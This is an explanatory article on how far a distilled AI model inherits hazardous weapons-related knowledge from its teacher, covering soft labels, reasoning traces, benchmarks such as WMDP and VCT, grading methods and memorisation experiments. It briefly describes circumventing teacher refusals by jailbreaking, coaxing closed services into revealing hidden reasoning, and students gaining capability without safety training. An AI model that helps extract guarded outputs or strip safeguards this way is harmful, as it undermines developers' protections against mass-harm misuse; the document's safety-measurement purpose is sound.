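# How much hazardous knowledge a distilled AI model inherits from its teacher

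## Distillation, hazardous knowledge and the three kinds of training signal

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large, expensive one. Training adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, also called weights) until its outputs resemble the teacher's on some set of inputs. Those inputs don't have to come from the teacher's training data, so a student can learn from a teacher without being trained on all the same documents.

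This means an obvious safety precaution can fail. A developer may remove from the student's training text every document containing hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and know-how that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. But if the teacher trained on such documents, some of their content may still shape its outputs and reach the student through them, giving the student a dangerous ability. How much the student learns this way depends on what kind of output it trains on and how much it already knew.

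An experiment with handwritten digits gives some reason to take the worry seriously. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student on a teacher's outputs after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its bias term for "3" was too low, and when the researchers corrected that one number, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. The student had learned about 3s from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits, which was higher for a 2 that looked a little like a 3 than for one that did not.

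Digits are an easy case, though, because they share strokes, so a network can plausibly piece together a 3 from what it learns about 2s and 8s. Nobody can work out one person's date of birth from other people's. The experiment shows that a student can still learn about a subject left out of its data, but it doesn't show how well distillation transfers isolated facts.

### What the student receives

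A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

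When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a teacher might give the next token logits of 6 for Canberra, 4 for Sydney, 3 for Melbourne and −2 for Tuesday (the numbers are invented). Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, softmax turns these into probabilities of 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.03%. This full set of probabilities is a **soft label**. Training on it pushes the student towards Canberra, and also towards treating Sydney as a much more plausible wrong answer than Tuesday. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 62%, 23%, 14% and 1%, so the ranking of the wrong answers has more influence on the student. The student minimises −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and pᵢ is the student's, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

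A **sampled answer** contains only the text the teacher produced, such as "Canberra". The sum then has one term, −log p(Canberra), and the student gets no information about the probabilities the teacher gave to "Sydney" and "Tuesday". About one sample in nine will be "Sydney", and the student will train on that error as if it were correct. A developer could estimate the teacher's probabilities from sampled answers only by asking the same question many times.

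A **reasoning trace**, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. For this question, it might read, "Sydney is the largest city, so people often guess it. The federal parliament sits in a purpose-built city between Sydney and Melbourne. That city is Canberra." The student receives this as ordinary text, without probabilities, but the text includes facts that the bare answer omits and the steps that lead from them to the answer.

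The signals differ greatly in size. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A soft label for one position in a text is therefore a list of 262,000 probabilities, nearly all of them negligible, whereas a sampled answer supplies one token for that position.

The three signals also differ in who can get them. A company that owns a model's weights can compute all three. So can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters, because they run it on their own hardware and can read every logit. Gemma 4, for example, is open-weight and has a thinking mode that writes out a reasoning trace, so its users can collect traces as well as logits. Customers of a closed service can often get only sampled answers. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) note in *Revisiting the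 Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that teacher logits are often unavailable from proprietary models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies typically hide the full reasoning trace too.

Soft labels are not always usable, even when the teacher's weights are open. Different model families split text into different tokens, and a student cannot use a probability for a token that its vocabulary lacks. Kajitsuka and colleagues give this mismatch as another reason people who distill reasoning mostly train on text alone.

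### Facts, skill and willingness

"Dangerous knowledge" combines three things that a student model may inherit separately. The first is facts, which a person could look up. The second is skill in using facts, such as planning a sequence of steps or working out why an attempt failed. The third is willingness to answer. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

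Facts and skill come apart quite visibly in Ministral 3, a family of small open-weight models from the French company Mistral. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, made three students of decreasing size from a model with 24 billion parameters, training them on soft labels:

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | MATH (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion parameters | 79.3 | 55.8 |
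| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 68.1 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | 59.2 | 60.1 |

The smallest student lost a quarter of the trivia score but still beat the 24-billion-parameter model at mathematics. In a separate comparison, the Mistral researchers changed only the teacher, replacing the pretrained version with an instruction-tuned one. The student's mathematics and coding improved markedly, while its scores on knowledge tests barely changed. These benchmarks are harmless and don't measure how much weapons knowledge transfers, but they suggest that a small student of a dangerous teacher may acquire much of its general technical competence and fewer of its facts.

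A change in a student's willingness to answer can also be mistaken for a change in its knowledge. If a student knows the answers to 60 of 100 sensitive questions but its developer has trained it to refuse them all, it scores zero. If someone then trains it on a teacher's answers about cooking and algebra, none of which is a refusal, it may refuse less often. Its score could rise as high as 60 even though the teacher supplied nothing on the sensitive subject. Conversely, a student that picks up its teacher's refusals will look ignorant of things it knows. Tests of hazardous knowledge therefore have to separate refusals from wrong answers.

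The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that a student can acquire its teacher's capabilities without the safety training. It gives the example of coding, where it warns that distilled models keep strong abilities but learn little, if any, of that training. Its brief includes no measurements of this, but the mechanism is simple. If someone asks a teacher only ordinary programming questions, the student gets thousands of useful answers to imitate and no refusals.

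### What the student knew beforehand

Most students today are pretrained, meaning that they have already learned to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. If that text included hazardous material, the student may have learned a good deal of it before distillation begins. A dangerous answer after distillation could then come from the teacher, from pretraining, or from a weakened refusal. Results are easier to interpret for a student that starts from random weights, since all its knowledge came from its training text or its teacher.

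The effect of distillation also depends on whether the student is already pretrained. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with ordinary next-token training for two students of one billion parameters each, using the same mixture of text. One student began with random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The other had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for 60 billion more. A moderate amount of soft labels improved both reasoning and factual recall in the student that began with random weights. In the pretrained student, soft labels still improved reasoning but did not beat ordinary training on factual recall at any setting.

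Their explanation is based on the teacher's confidence. They sorted trivia-style facts into five groups by how concentrated the teacher's probabilities were on each. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most confident group and 5% in the least confident one. The facts a pretrained student still lacks are therefore mostly ones the teacher is unsure about. On the least certain facts, training on an equal mix of soft labels and the ordinary objective pushed the student towards the correct token about half as hard as ordinary training did.

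Applied to hazardous knowledge, this would mean that a pretrained student already has the common facts and gets only a faint signal about the obscure ones. However, the training text in these experiments contained the correct token, so ordinary training could supply the fact and soft labels diluted it. A developer who has removed the dangerous documents has no such text, so even a faint signal from the teacher would be a gain. He and colleagues did not test that case.

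A pretrained student may also have little left to gain from reasoning traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' traces for mathematics problems, and most of the students did worse than before. Earlier studies missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another. Distillation usually did help on 15 other tasks, chosen because the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points. A student's final score is therefore a poor guide to what it inherited unless the student was also tested before distillation.

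To create Ministral 3, Mistral deleted whole layers of the teacher, narrowed the rest, and used the remaining weights to initialize the student. Such a student inherits from the teacher's weights as well as its outputs, so filtering only the outputs could not guarantee a student free of hazardous knowledge.

### From compressed classifiers to open model families

The idea is older than language models. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed in 2006 that a single small model could learn what a large collection of models had learned, and Hinton and colleagues built on that work when they introduced temperature and the name "distillation". On the full set of digits, their large teacher made 67 errors, a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146, and the same smaller network made 74 when it also trained on the teacher's soft labels.

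The next training signal was sampled text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) tested two methods on machine translation, where an output is a whole sentence. One trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for each word of existing human translations. The other, cruder method had the teacher translate the entire training set, then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The cruder method did better on German and about equally well on Thai, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Yet the student was trained on surprisingly little of the teacher's distribution. For German, the teacher's single translation of a sentence carried on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Withholding probabilities therefore may not protect a teacher very much, at least for a task with a narrow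 range of good answers.

Today's distillation of reasoning developed from this method. The teacher writes reasoning traces and answers, and the developer keeps the traces that end in the correct answer and trains the student on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled several smaller models from its reasoning model R1 and released them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Developers of open model families now use soft labels and sampled text together. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that first learned to imitate larger teachers' text, written both with and without reasoning, and then to match a teacher's logits on their own text, a method called on-policy distillation. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training process, and the Qwen developers used the same recipe for the lightweight models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's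 Gemma 3 learned from a teacher both during and after pretraining, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). The Gemma Team describes both stages as similar for Gemma 4, so its training probably involved some distillation too.

For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in mathematics, coding and other domains, then merged them into one student by on-policy distillation, using each teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the company's previous recipe. Distillation is used here to give the finished model its specialists' abilities, rather than to shrink a model. If one specialist had hazardous knowledge, the student would be trained to match it in the same way as the other teachers.

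The Frontier Model Forum calls all of this authorized distillation. It happens inside a company, or under a permissive licence for an open model, and the developer may have access to the teacher's probabilities and internal activations. What the Forum calls adversarial distillation typically relies on covert or indirect access to outputs alone, and often breaks the terms of service. The people collecting data especially want reasoning traces. If the service hides them, they try to get the model to reveal them, or ask it to critique and grade other reasoning and keep its explanations. The student's capability depends partly on how many outputs they obtain and how much computing power they have.

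The distinction is about permission and access, and neither settles how much hazardous knowledge the student inherits. A company that distills its own unfiltered model into a small one and publishes the weights has permission and the richest training signal available, but the student may still be hazardous. An outsider querying a closed service gets only sampled answers and any reasoning the service exposes, and the teacher refuses the most dangerous questions. But the outsider also decides whether the student gets any safety training.

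## Measuring what a student took from its teacher

To measure what a student gained from distillation, researchers need at least three scores on the same test: the student's before training, the student's afterwards, and the teacher's. From these they can work out the share of the gap recovered:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student answers 40% of the questions correctly before distillation and 60% afterwards, and its teacher answers 80%. The student has gained 20 of the 40 points that separated it from its teacher, so it has recovered half of the gap. A share of 0 means the student's score did not change, a share of 1 means it matched the teacher's, and a negative share usually means it fell. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to show how much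 training on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions improved open models at chemical weapons tasks.

Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test raise all three scores, but they don't by themselves distort the share of knowledge recovered. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, or 1/4 + 3k/4. Subtracting one score from another removes the 1/4, and dividing one difference by the other removes the 3/4. This works only if the student doesn't get better at guessing during training.

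### Small gaps and refusing teachers

A student that goes from 78% to 80% under a teacher that scores 82% has also recovered half of the gap. But on a test of 1,000 questions, a two-point change is well within the range of chance. The share recovered is also very sensitive to the teacher's score here. If the teacher had happened to score 79%, the same two points would be 200% of the gap.

Averaging over several tasks doesn't necessarily help. If a student recovers 20% of the gap on nine tasks and 300% on a tenth where the gap is tiny, its average is 48%, which isn't close to its result on any of the tasks.

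A teacher that refuses questions makes the gap between it and the student look smaller than it is. Say the teacher knows 80% of the answers but refuses so often that it scores 50%. A student that improves from 40% to 48% then appears to have recovered 80% of the gap, when it has really recovered 20%. If the teacher refuses still more and scores 30%, the share becomes −80%, as if distillation had made the student worse. Kaunismaa and colleagues avoided this by scoring a jailbroken teacher, one whose refusals they had circumvented. They also started from students that other developers had modified never to refuse, so a student could not gain points just by refusing less.

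The result also depends on which model's score goes into the formula. On one task, a student of Claude 4 Opus recovered about 180% of the gap. The researchers had measured that gap to an older and weaker model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that they could compare students of different teachers on one scale. The 180% means that the student outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it doesn't show how close the student came to its own teacher.

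### Crediting the gain to the teacher's knowledge

Even an accurate share only measures how much the student improved. To find out why it improved, researchers have to train other students differently and compare them. Here is an invented set of results on a test of hazardous knowledge:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Student, untouched | 40 |
| Student trained on its own answers | 44 |
| Student trained on textbooks | 47 |
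| Student of a teacher that lacks the hazardous knowledge | 52 |
| Student of a teacher that has it | 60 |
| The teacher that has it | 80 |

The untouched student shows that 40 of the 60 points in the fifth row were there before distillation.

For the second row, the student answers the same questions the teacher would have answered, then trains on its own answers. This adds no new facts, so any gain must come from the training itself. The student might have got used to the format, started writing longer answers or stopped refusing. The gain from this training accounts for 4 of the 20 points.

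Training a student on textbooks instead of a teacher's answers tests whether it needed the teacher or whether any decent text on the subject would have done. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks, compared with 9.7 million tokens of the teacher's answers and 7 to 9 million of the student's own. The comparison puts textbooks at a slight disadvantage because they aren't written as answers to questions, so a student may learn the chemistry without learning to present it. They also briefly tried turning the textbooks into questions and answers.

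The fourth row matters most for hazardous knowledge. A good teacher passes on general skill, such as planning a procedure in a sensible order, which can raise a student's score on dangerous questions even if the teacher knows nothing dangerous. Ideally, the two teachers would have the same size and training, except that one never saw the hazardous documents. Their students' scores differ by 8 points in the table, so only a fifth of the gap can be attributed to the teacher's hazardous knowledge, although the student recovered half of it.

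Kaunismaa and colleagues used a single teacher and changed the subject it wrote about. Training a student on the teacher's answers about inorganic chemistry closed about a third as much of the gap as training it on answers about organic synthesis, which is closer to the weapons tasks. The two sets of answers were similar in length and formatting, so the student wasn't just copying a style. The student may have learned facts about organic chemistry or become better at it, and this comparison can't separate the two.

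A suitable pair of teachers exists. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. The researchers built the models to study filtering rather than distillation, but anyone can download them and use them as teachers.

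The same models also provide the last comparison, a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. On 868 multiple-choice questions about biology, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. A student of this size that trained on the filtered text while also learning from a knowledgeable teacher would probably have scored about 34% without the teacher, so only points above that could count as inherited. If it reached 43%, it would have learned about as much from the teacher as the unfiltered model learned from the documents the filter removed. If it stopped there while the teacher scored 80%, the limit might be its size or the amount of training, rather than anything missing from the teacher's outputs.

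O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the 9-point difference arose because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the difference stayed.

### The WMDP benchmark

Those 868 questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that researchers widely use to test safeguards against hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

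The WMDP questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and the developers removed anything they judged sensitive. WMDP is therefore a proxy, and a student's gain on it is only indirect evidence that the student became more dangerous. Li and colleagues tested the proxy on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning (further training meant to remove the knowledge). This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

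In the standard way of scoring WMDP, software shows the model a question with options A to D, reads the logits for those four letters and records the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write anything. A model trained to refuse might put 95% of its probability on the first word of a refusal, 3% on B and less than 1% on each of the other letters, but the software would still record B.

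This scoring gets round many refusals, but not all of them. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on WMDP's subjects. Its biology score under this scoring fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, close to what guessing would give. The researchers recovered part of the loss by reading answers from the model's middle layers, without changing any weights, so the model still had knowledge that the score missed. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model with refusal training lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, although Li and colleagues say that low-scoring models probably lack it. If a student had been trained to refuse in this way, distillation could raise its score by more than 30 points merely by undoing the refusals.

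Reading the logits also requires access to them, and it doesn't let a reasoning model work through the question first. Researchers can instead let the model write an answer and then extract the letter, but they then need to count refusals and badly formatted answers separately. Either way, they have to use the same method on the student before and after training.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can often work out the answer from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A student that starts at 25% and learns only this trick from a teacher that scores 80% would recover 38% of the gap between them.

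They also gave three models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer for 405 questions, almost a third of the total. The researchers removed those, which left the 868 used above. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest, so much of its score on the full test may have had little to do with biology.

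A stricter version of the test doesn't show the model the answer options. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, so some of the 9 points by which they beat chance on the 868 questions probably came from skill at multiple choice.

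As Li and colleagues point out, a model with a high score may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. WMDP mainly measures facts, so it could also miss a student that inherited its teacher's planning ability but few of its facts.

### How much room the tests leave

WMDP has also become too easy to separate good models from one another. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open-weight models on WMDP and on two harder tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT). All figures are percentages:

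| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 25.7 | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 40.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 39.4 |
| Human experts | – | – | – | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Refusals explain almost none of the differences on WMDP biology and chemistry. Only gpt-oss-120b refused any of those questions, and it refused fewer than 2% of them.

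None of these models is another's teacher here, but their scores illustrate how hard it is to measure what a student inherits. If Code World Model were the student and Llama 4 Maverick the teacher, the gap in biology would be 8 points. If the student reached 82% after distillation, its gain would be about 4 points, give or take 3, based on the margins of error that Meta reports. It could have recovered anywhere from a tenth of the gap to more than four-fifths. Testing it on the same questions before and after distillation would narrow that range somewhat. In chemistry, Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, scores within 1.3 points of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so there is no measurable gap to recover.

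The harder tests leave more room for higher scores. VCT's questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments. They often depend on practical know-how, and VCT's developers meant the answers to be impossible to find on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. HPCT has similar questions about pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. Meta used versions of both tests in which a question can have several correct options, and this format alone probably lowers scores considerably. On Meta's own biology test, the four models scored 70% to 77% on questions with one correct option and 29% to 42% on questions with several.

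Even so, the strongest models have scored above the human baselines for some time. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that when VCT came out in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop VCT, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model beat the expert scores on all of the question-and-answer tests. By November, every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored above the expert reference on HPCT, from 48.3% to 61%.

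For distillation, the distance between teacher and student matters more than the distance to human experts. Code World Model's 31% on HPCT is 30 points below the best score in the Beam report. If the two teams ran the test the same way, that gap is more than three times as wide as the one on WMDP biology. Both tests are short, though. Meta used the 101 VCT questions that don't need images, and its margins of error on VCT and HPCT run from 6 to 9 points. Meta also lists both tests as private, so fewer researchers can use them.

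Tests that have a model carry out a task aren't necessarily harder than tests that ask it questions. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets AI agents biology tasks, some models already get perfect scores on two tasks with well-documented methods. They did worst on a task with no published protocol. A task like that might distinguish a student that has memorised its teacher's methods from one that can devise its own.

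### Grading written answers

Open-ended tests come closer than multiple-choice tests to measuring whether a model can give someone a usable procedure for a weapon, but they are much harder to grade. There are many ways to write a correct procedure, and a single wrong step can make an otherwise excellent one useless. Few people are qualified to judge, so researchers often have a model grade the answers from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) includes 70 such questions on rare biological expertise.

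Kaunismaa and colleagues tested two ways of grading answers to their chemical weapons tasks, which measure hazardous capability directly. In the first, they had a model write many good answers to each task, listed the technical keywords that kept appearing, and scored an answer by how many of those keywords it contained. In the second, a grading model compared each answer with several reference answers, one part of the procedure at a time, on accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense together. The reference answers didn't have to be correct, because they served only as a fixed point of comparison.

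Chemical weapons experts then read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and judged which answer in each pair would be more useful to an attacker. The comparison method agreed with them 88% of the time. The keyword rubric agreed 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. Length is a problem for both methods because a longer answer has room for more keywords and looks more detailed, so the researchers kept answers to similar lengths in nearly all of their experiments.

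The two methods differed more in detecting mistakes. The researchers had a model insert realistic errors into good answers, for example by changing a solvent or the order of the steps. Comparison lowered the score for 50.9% of the errors, while the rubric lowered it for 10.5%. Even with comparison, about half of the errors did not lower the score, so a student could match its teacher's score with a procedure that would fail.

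They also graded published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals. Grading by comparison rated these well above the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But under the rubric, Claude's answers contained 82% of the keywords, while the published procedures contained about 40%, no more than the answers of the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. The keywords had come from AI models' answers, so the rubric favored text written like an AI model's.

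This bias is a particular problem in a distillation experiment, because the student trains on a model's writing and will pick up its vocabulary whether or not it learns the chemistry. For the weapons tasks, the keywords came from a model closely related to the teacher. As the student, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when measured by the rubric and 38.8% when measured by the comparison.

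## Soft labels computed on a fixed body of text

The simplest way to distill with soft labels uses existing text, such as a collection of web pages, so neither model has to write any. At every position in the text, the student trains to match the teacher's soft label.

How much hazardous knowledge could pass this way depends on what the text contains. If the developer has removed every hazardous document, the student can learn it only from the probabilities the teacher assigns on harmless text. If the documents are still there, the student trains on them directly, and the teacher's probabilities may increase or decrease how much of them it remembers. Researchers using harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as random labels, sums and web pages, have found large leaks when the stand-ins were filtered out of the text and very small ones when they were left in.

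### Forward KL and temperature

The usual training loss is the forward KL divergence (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

As before, qᵢ and pᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, here computed at the same temperature T. This loss differs from the earlier one, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, only by the teacher's entropy. The student can't change that entropy, so minimising either loss trains the student in the same way.

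Each term is weighted by the teacher's probability. The student therefore pays heavily for neglecting a token the teacher thinks likely, and very little for misjudging tokens the teacher thinks almost impossible. (Reverse KL, which weights by the student's probabilities instead, is more common when the student writes the text.)

A teacher that has memorised a fact is nearly certain of it, so at a temperature of 1 its soft label contains little besides the answer. Suppose a teacher has memorised the birthplace of an invented person and gives four towns the logits 12, 5, 3 and 0:

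| Temperature | Leeds | Hull | Bath | Truro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.90% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 75% | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 35% | 24% | 22% | 19% |

A student that gives Leeds the correct 99.90% but treats the other three towns as equally likely has a loss of only 0.0007 at a temperature of 1, so training has almost nothing left to correct. At a temperature of 4, the same student's loss is 0.032, more than 40 times as large, and all of it comes from the logits of the three wrong towns. Developers often also multiply the loss by T², because raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments that training makes to the weights.

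The temperature can also be set too low or too high. As it approaches zero, the soft label becomes just the answer "Leeds". As it grows very large, all four towns end up at 25% and the label contains no information.

The teacher computes all its logits from one set of weights, which training adjusted to fit everything the teacher memorised. The small probabilities it gives to three wrong birthplaces for one person therefore depend slightly on what it memorised about other people. With enough of these probabilities, a student may be able to infer what the teacher memorised about those other people.

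### Recovering memorised pairs from the labels of other pairs

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this by training a teacher until it had memorised a set of random inputs, each paired with a random label. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Because the labels are random, the student can't infer the unseen ones from a rule, so if it beats chance, the information came from the teacher.

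In the simplest example, the inputs were points on a plane and each belonged to one of three classes. Students trained on 60% of the points, with only the class of each point as its label, classified about 30% of the other points correctly, which is roughly chance. Students trained on soft labels for the same points got about 50% right. With 20 classes and a larger network, the figures were 6% and 66%.

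The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes. Such a model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The teacher picks one class if z is positive and the other if z is negative, so a bare label gives only the sign of z. The student can calculate z itself from a soft label, using z = T log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of the first class. Because the student also has the input, each soft label gives it a linear equation in which only the 1,000 weights are unknown.

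Suppose the teacher has memorised 1,300 random pairs and the student gets soft labels for 80% of them. That gives 1,040 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which are the student's weights. With random inputs, only the teacher's weights satisfy all the equations, so a student that solves them will give the teacher's answer to any input, including the 260 pairs it never saw.

If the teacher had memorised only 1,200 pairs, 80% of them would give 960 equations, 40 too few to determine the weights. The student would still beat chance on the unseen pairs, but it would make mistakes. A linear model with 1,000 weights can memorise only about 2,000 random pairs, so a student needs soft labels for at least half of the pairs to recover the teacher completely. In experiments with 1,600 weights and 80% of the pairs, recovery began at 1.26 pairs per weight, close to the 1.25 predicted by theory.

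With more classes, the student must train on a smaller share of the pairs the teacher has memorised. The model has more weights, but each soft label also contains more probabilities, so the number of soft labels required stays about the same, while the teacher can memorise many more pairs. This result is for linear models, but it could matter for language models, which choose between hundreds of thousands of tokens.

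Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. In some runs the student scored below 100% on its training pairs and lower still on unseen pairs, and then both scores jumped to 100% together. Behrens and Zdeborová think there are two separate solutions, one that memorises the soft labels and one that reproduces the teacher's whole function. Even students that only memorised the soft labels did better than chance on unseen pairs. The student didn't have to be the same size as the teacher. When trained on 30% of the pairs, a student with half the teacher's hidden units did as well as one with twice as many.

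The researchers also tested a task that follows a rule, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained the teacher, a small transformer (the type of network used in language models), on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped when it had memorised those sums but had not learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students that received enough of the teacher's soft labels correctly answered all the memorised sums that had been withheld from them. On sums the teacher had never trained on, the students did no better than the teacher, even after training five times as long.

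At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were little more than answers, and students given enough of them learned addition from them and outperformed the teacher. Students trained at a high temperature copied the teacher more closely, including the gaps in what it had learned.

The closest they came to a real language model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They replaced its usual output with a choice between 1,000 classes and trained it on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random class. Students that also started from GPT-2 then trained on soft labels at a temperature of 20:

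| Share of the pairs the student trained on | Unseen pairs | Unseen pairs it got right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52% |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65% |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. At the lowest setting, a student trained on soft labels for 1,200 pairs got about 1,000 others right. None of the GPT-2 students recovered the teacher completely, so the neat thresholds of the linear case don't apply directly.

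These results show that soft labels can leak facts that appear nowhere in the student's data, but they don't give a rate that applies to weapons knowledge. All the pairs had the same form, the teacher was fine-tuned on nothing else, and the student was trained on at least one pair for every four it was tested on. In a large model, a hazardous fact is one among a great many unrelated facts, and a developer who has filtered the text won't train the student on a fifth of the hazardous ones. Behrens and Zdeborová say they don't know how far their thresholds apply to deeper networks or natural data.

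### What happens when developers discard the small probabilities

The leak also depends on the smallest entries in each soft label. Behrens and Zdeborová set these entries to zero in a network with 100 classes. Where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher, zeroing even one of the 100 entries made recovery much worse, and zeroing 10 or 50 made it worse still.

They then removed one class in two ways. When they deleted every training example of the class but left its entry in the soft labels of other examples, the student still did well on it, much as Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without having seen any. When they kept the examples but deleted the class's entry from the other classes' soft labels, accuracy on that class collapsed and the other classes were nearly unaffected. In this experiment, removing a subject from the training inputs was much less effective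 at keeping it from the student than removing it from the labels.

Developers who distill language models routinely discard the teacher's small probabilities for reasons unrelated to safety. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing every probability for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. A common solution is to store only the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position.

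Discarding the teacher's less likely tokens distorts the label as well as removing information. If a teacher gives two tokens 60% and 20%, and the developer discards the remaining 20%, the loss pushes the student towards 75%, 25% and zero for everything else. The student becomes overconfident about likely tokens and is trained to treat rare ones as impossible. When the correct token is a rare one, training on the cut-down label is worse than training on the text alone.

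Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect of keeping only the teacher's top tokens in the soft labels, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 300-million-parameter student. The student's loss on the training corpus was 2.81 when trained without a teacher and 2.75 with full soft labels. With only the top 12 tokens, the loss was 2.87, worse than without a teacher. Keeping the top 300 tokens gave only about three-quarters of the benefit of full soft labels.

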